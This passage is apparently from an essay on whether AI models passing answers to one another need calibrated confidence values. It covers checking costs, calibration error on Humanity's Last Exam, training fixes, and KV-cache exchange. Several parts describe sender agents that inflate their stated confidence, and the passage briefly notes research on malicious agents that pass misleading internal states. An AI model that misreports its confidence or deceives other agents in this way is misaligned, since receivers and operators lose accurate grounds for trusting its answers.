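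A small change to the prompt can also make a map out of date. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, asked o3 to explain its confidence as well as its answer. The model did not give the explanations, but its average confidence on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, still rose from 84% to 90%, while its accuracy stayed at about 97%.

This reply shows that someone has to measure each new version, but not that the sender has to. A new sender that claims to be calibrated has no record on the receiver's tasks either. Who measures mostly affects how many checked answers are needed. Suppose ten receivers each use the same ten senders, every sender changes four times a year, and each measurement takes the 246 checked answers calculated earlier for one confidence level. If every receiver measures every sender, the total is 98,400 checked answers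 a year. If each provider measures its own model once per version, the total is 9,840. Receivers benefit from this reduction only if the provider's test tasks resemble their own.

### Advisory

Nobody appears to have published a full argument for the advisory position, so the following version is a reconstruction. c4tz's MARC proposal comes close to the position in practice because it accepts uncalibrated values and warns receivers not to assume that "high" means the same thing from every deployment.

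1. A receiver can run tests, inspect the sender's evidence, or keep its own record of how the sender's answers turned out.
2. This evidence concerns the receiver's own tasks, which the sender's calibration record may not cover.
3. Uncalibrated values can still be useful. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident in Burleigh's study, yet its values worked for routing.
4. So senders should calibrate their values where they can, but receivers should not make it a condition.

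Because checking takes resources, a receiving model often uses the confidence value to decide whether to check. An inflated value can lead it to skip the checks it most needs.

#### When checking costs less than trusting

Suppose a check costs $k$ points and always shows whether an answer is right. As before, the receiver gains 1 point from accepting a right answer and loses 4 from accepting a wrong one. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, accepting it unchecked yields $5q-4$ on average, declining it yields 0, and checking it first yields $q-k$. Checking is the best choice when

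$$k < q \quad\text{and}\quad k < 4(1-q).$$

The table applies this rule to B's answers. One receiver believes B's stated 0.9, and the other knows that the true figure is 0.65.

| Cost of a check | Checking is best if $q$ is between | Points per answer, believing 0.9 | Points per answer, knowing 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.99 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 and 0.93 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
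| 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.88 | −0.75 | +0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 and 0.83 | −0.75 | 0 |

When a check deducts less than 0.4 points, B's miscalibration does no harm, because the receiver would check even if B's 0.9 were accurate. Above 0.4, a receiver that relies on B's stated confidence stops checking and loses points. Calibration therefore matters most when checking deducts many points or is impossible.

A supporter of the advisory position could answer that a receiver should check a new sender's first answers regardless of their stated confidence. If each check deducts 0.5 points, checking loses 0.1 points per answer when the sender is like A, whose stated confidence of 0.9 is accurate, and saves 0.9 points per answer when it is like B. Checking is therefore worthwhile if more than one in ten new senders is like B. About 25 answers would usually be enough to tell the two apart.

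Reading the sender's evidence is a weaker check than running a test, at least for current models. In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, receivers sometimes adopted a wrong draft even though their own documents supported the right answer.

#### Slow and unknown outcomes

A receiver can't build a record quickly if outcomes take months. Suppose it receives ten answers a day and each outcome arrives six months later. Collecting 246 outcomes would take about seven months, and the sender might change in that time. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Claude Opus 4.6 in its results for February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in those for May. A receiver that switched from one to the other in May would not yet have any outcomes for Opus 4.6.

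Sometimes nobody ever learns the outcome, for example whether a summary left out something that would have changed a reader's mind. Neither the receiver nor the provider can then measure the sender's calibration on these tasks. A strict version of the essential position would rule out using the confidence value at all. The advisory position allows the receiver to treat it as weak evidence, perhaps alongside a calibration record from similar tasks. The receiver could also learn some outcomes by paying experts to judge a sample, as Burleigh did for marking decisions, though this is expensive.

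### Temporary

The argument for the temporary position is also a reconstruction. It assumes that receivers need calibration requirements only because present models misjudge or misreport how reliable they are, and that this will change. Models might become well calibrated without anyone requiring it, developers might train models to interpret one another's confidence values, or models might exchange their reasoning or internal states instead of a number. Any of these changes would make the requirements unnecessary wherever it happened.

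#### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has the longest public record of calibration across model releases. Its calibration error resembles ECE, but it squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

The table combines results from Han and colleagues, the encyclopedia article on *Humanity's Last Exam*, and Scale AI's leaderboard for that benchmark.

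| Model | Results from | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April 2025 | 8.0% | 83% |
| o3, high effort | April 2025 | 20.3% | 34% |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51% |
| Most accurate entry | Autumn 2026 | 54.8% | 39% |
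| Second most accurate entry | Autumn 2026 | 46.5% | 20% |

Calibration error has clearly fallen since the exam came out. In autumn 2026, the leaderboard had 55 entries. The 22 with accuracy below 10% had an average calibration error of 80%, while the 11 that had accuracy above 30% and listed a calibration error averaged 45%.

However, higher accuracy could account for all of this difference. Average accuracy was 6% in the weaker group and 41% in the stronger one. A model that stated 86% on every question would have an error of 80% at the lower accuracy and 45% at the higher one, even though its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.4 Pro fits this pattern, since its accuracy was 13 points higher than GPT-5 Pro's and its error was 11 points lower. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6, but its error was no lower.

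A low error can mislead as well. Han and colleagues replaced o3's confidence values with random numbers, and its error rose only from 34% to 36%, which was not a significant difference. o3 had a much lower error than o1 mainly because its confidence averaged 55% instead of 93%. On the easy GSM8k problems, o3 was underconfident by about 13 points, so lowering all its values to suit the exam would have made them worse there.

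The entry with an error of 20% is the best sign of progress. Its average confidence was at most about 67%, and random confidence values would probably give a higher error. Even so, a model with the same accuracy that always stated 50% confidence would have an error of only about 4%.

Faults in the exam inflate the calibration errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On the text-only questions, the corrections raised the accuracy of seven models by an average of 9 points and lowered their calibration errors by 9. The lowest error, that of Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 40% to 32%. Wrong answer keys therefore explain part of the error but not most of it. The corrections may also slightly favour the models, because frontier models helped check questions and propose corrections.

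The same study contains some evidence of real improvement. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, accuracy on the original questions rose by 9 points and the error fell by 15, more than the rise in accuracy would explain.

The way the organisers chose the questions also makes the trend hard to interpret. They accepted a question only if several frontier models of the time failed it, so the exam over-represents questions those models got wrong. They did not filter the questions against later models, which could make those models look better calibrated by comparison. Calibration errors on ordinary work are probably smaller for all these models.

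#### What post-training does to calibration

Post-training can worsen calibration. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful outputs, can increase overconfidence. It also describes a way to train against this, in which the model predicts its chance of answering a question correctly and then attempts the question many times. A proper scoring rule compares the prediction with the share of correct attempts.

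Other work suggests that models already contain much of the information needed to state calibrated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in a model's hidden states, meaning a pattern of numbers that varies with some property, that gave a well-calibrated estimate of whether the answer was right. The direction that varied with the model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to it, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. Reading the internal estimate and steering the model to state it improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7.

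*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar effect from training. Before training, the model's errors were mostly confident. Afterward, it gave its wrong answers much lower confidence and reasoned no less accurately, though the size of the effect varied between datasets.

Prompting models for better confidence values seems to reduce their accuracy less than it used to. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* tested a prompting method on models that judged whether a text was faithful to its source. The method improved the calibration of nearly every model. It also made the older models' judgements less accurate, but not those of the newest flagship models.

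Developers can therefore produce better-calibrated models, and doing so may soon be easy, but they still need a reason to do it. Scale AI ranks models by accuracy, and its entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 gives no calibration error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that SWE-bench, a test made from 2,294 real programming problems, gives an incorrect fix the same score as an admission of uncertainty.

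Even if every new model were calibrated on its developer's tests, its confidence values might not be accurate on a receiver's harder tasks. This could matter less on some tasks as models become more accurate. All four OpenAI models that Han and colleagues tested answered about 96% of the GSM8k problems correctly, so a receiver that needs 80% accuracy on such problems could accept every answer and ignore the confidence values. But as models improve, operators will probably give them harder work, where the values matter again.

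#### Models trained together

When a developer trains a receiver on one sender's messages, the receiver can learn what that sender's 0.8 means, even if it does not mean 80%. The pair then does not need calibration in the ordinary sense.

However, the receiver becomes dependent on the sender it was trained with. A new sender with a different confidence scale could mislead it, much as random values misled MASCAL's mathematics reviewer.

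Companies could train their models together only if they shared the models or large numbers of messages. To avoid a separate arrangement for each pair of models, a developer could train one receiver on many senders and tell it which sender wrote each message. The receiver would then learn each sender's calibration map during training, and would have to learn a new one whenever a sender changed. Joint training could realistically replace calibration inside one company, where the same developer decides when each model changes.

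#### Exchanging reasoning or internal states

If a receiving model could see everything behind an answer, it might judge the answer's reliability for itself. Sending it the full written reasoning has not reliably made this possible. When Shi and colleagues passed complete responses between models in their maze task, the models solved almost no mazes.

Researchers have also tried passing the sender's KV cache instead of text. The cache holds a key and a value for each token the model has processed. The key is used to determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information they take from it. Normally the receiver gets only the sender's text and has to process it from the start. If both models have the same architecture, the receiver can load the sender's cache and continue as though it had processed the material itself. *KVMARK* (2026) reports that earlier work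 found this more accurate than text on mathematics, common-sense and programming tasks, with no additional training.

*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists several methods and adds its own, called KITE.

| Method | Year | What the sender passes on |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | 2024 | A weighted average of the vectors that represent tokens |
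| AC | 2025 | The hidden state of the last token |
| ThoughtComm | 2026 | A compressed form of the hidden states |
| Interlat | 2026 | A sequence of hidden states from the last layer |
| C2C | 2026 | The KV cache, converted for the receiver |
| LatentMAS | 2026 | The KV cache from all layers |
| KITE | 2026 | The KV cache from one important layer |

The best argument for the third route is that hidden states can contain a good estimate of whether an answer is right, so a receiver might be able to recover this estimate even if the sender's stated confidence is wrong. But the gains in accuracy do not show that receivers do this. A receiver could do better simply because it has more of the sender's information, and still fail to detect when the sender is wrong. Researchers could test this by selecting cases in which the sender was wrong and comparing how often receivers rejected its answer when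 given internal states, text, or text plus a calibrated value.

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a learned transformation from the sender's cache to the receiver's. Ten different models could need 90 transformations, one for each pairing of sender and receiver, which is also the number of direct conversions they could need between confidence scales. Calibration would need only ten maps, one per model. A developer would have to retrain a transformation if a new version changed the model's internal representations.

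Internal states are no more trustworthy than confidence values if the sender is dishonest. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) studies malicious agents that pass on KV caches, and notes that most research in the area assumes the agents cooperate. *KVMARK* addresses a separate danger, that someone alters a cache in transit. Its watermark concerns whether the cache was altered, so an unaltered cache could still come from a model that was wrong.

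Internal states such as a KV cache could replace the confidence values passed between models, but the last model in the chain often has to act through a program that can't read them. If that program applies a threshold to decide whether to install a bug fix, it still needs a probability from that model.

### Three cases

The arguments carry different weight in different settings, depending on who controls the models and how easily anyone can check the answers.

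#### A cascade inside one company

A company that runs a small and a large model can label a sample of its own tasks and use it to choose a confidence threshold for the small model. It doesn't need calibrated values for this, so the essential position is too strong. The company does need to reset the threshold when it changes models. If an operator replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and kept Burleigh's threshold for Haiku, almost all of Gemini's answers would clear it.

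Calibration becomes more useful if the company has several products and errors are more serious in some than in others, since one calibration map for the small model could be used for all of them.

The company is also in the best position to train its models together or have them exchange internal states. However, the cascade has to decide whether to run the large model before that model can read anything. Passing on the small model's KV cache might improve the large model's answer, but it can't replace the confidence value used to make that decision.

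#### A marketplace of unknown agents

In a marketplace, a receiver may use an agent only a few times. If it checks five answers that B reported at 0.9, B will get at least four of them right 43% of the time, so five checks can't reliably show that B is overconfident. The marketplace operator could pool receivers' results. If 200 receivers each reported on five answers from the same agent, the operator would have 1,000 results.

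A receiver that picks the most confident agent is especially vulnerable to exaggeration. Suppose 20 agents offer to do a task. Nineteen report 0.85 and are right 85% of the time, while one reports 0.95 and is right half the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is only about 2 percentage points, but the receiver always picks the exaggerating agent. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4, the receiver loses an average of 1.5 points per answer, while any of the other agents would have earned it an average of 0.25.

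The essential position is most convincing here, if "calibrated" means that someone other than the sender has measured the calibration. The advisory position still works for answers the receiver can easily check before acting on them. Better models alone would not make the requirement temporary, because a provider that earns more from inflated values can change what its model reports. Joint training is impractical for agents with no prior connection. To use a KV cache from an unknown agent, the receiver would need a transformation that nobody has trained, and the cache itself could be misleading.

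#### Code that tests can check

If a bug fix comes with good tests, the receiver can run them and largely ignore the sender's confidence. A stated probability of passing is useless once the tests have run, but when tests are slow it could save time by showing which of several fixes to try first. That requires only discrimination, meaning that fixes more likely to pass get higher confidence.

Tests can miss errors, and the sender's accuracy then matters again. Assume that right fixes always pass and that the tests catch a share $s$ of the wrong ones. The probability that a fix is right after it passes is

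$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-s)}.$$

| Share of wrong fixes caught | Right after passing, if 90% were right before | Right after passing, if 65% were right before |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 50% | 95% | 79% |
| 0% | 90% | 65% |

A receiver that needs 80% accuracy can accept every fix that passes its tests, from either sender, if the tests catch 90% of the wrong ones. If they catch only half, it should decline B's fixes even when they pass, but it would accept them if it believed B's stated confidence of 0.9. The tests must catch at least 54% of B's wrong fixes for the ones that pass to be accurate enough. A receiver that doesn't know what share of wrong fixes its tests miss should therefore record the fixes that passed and later failed, although some failures may take months to appear.
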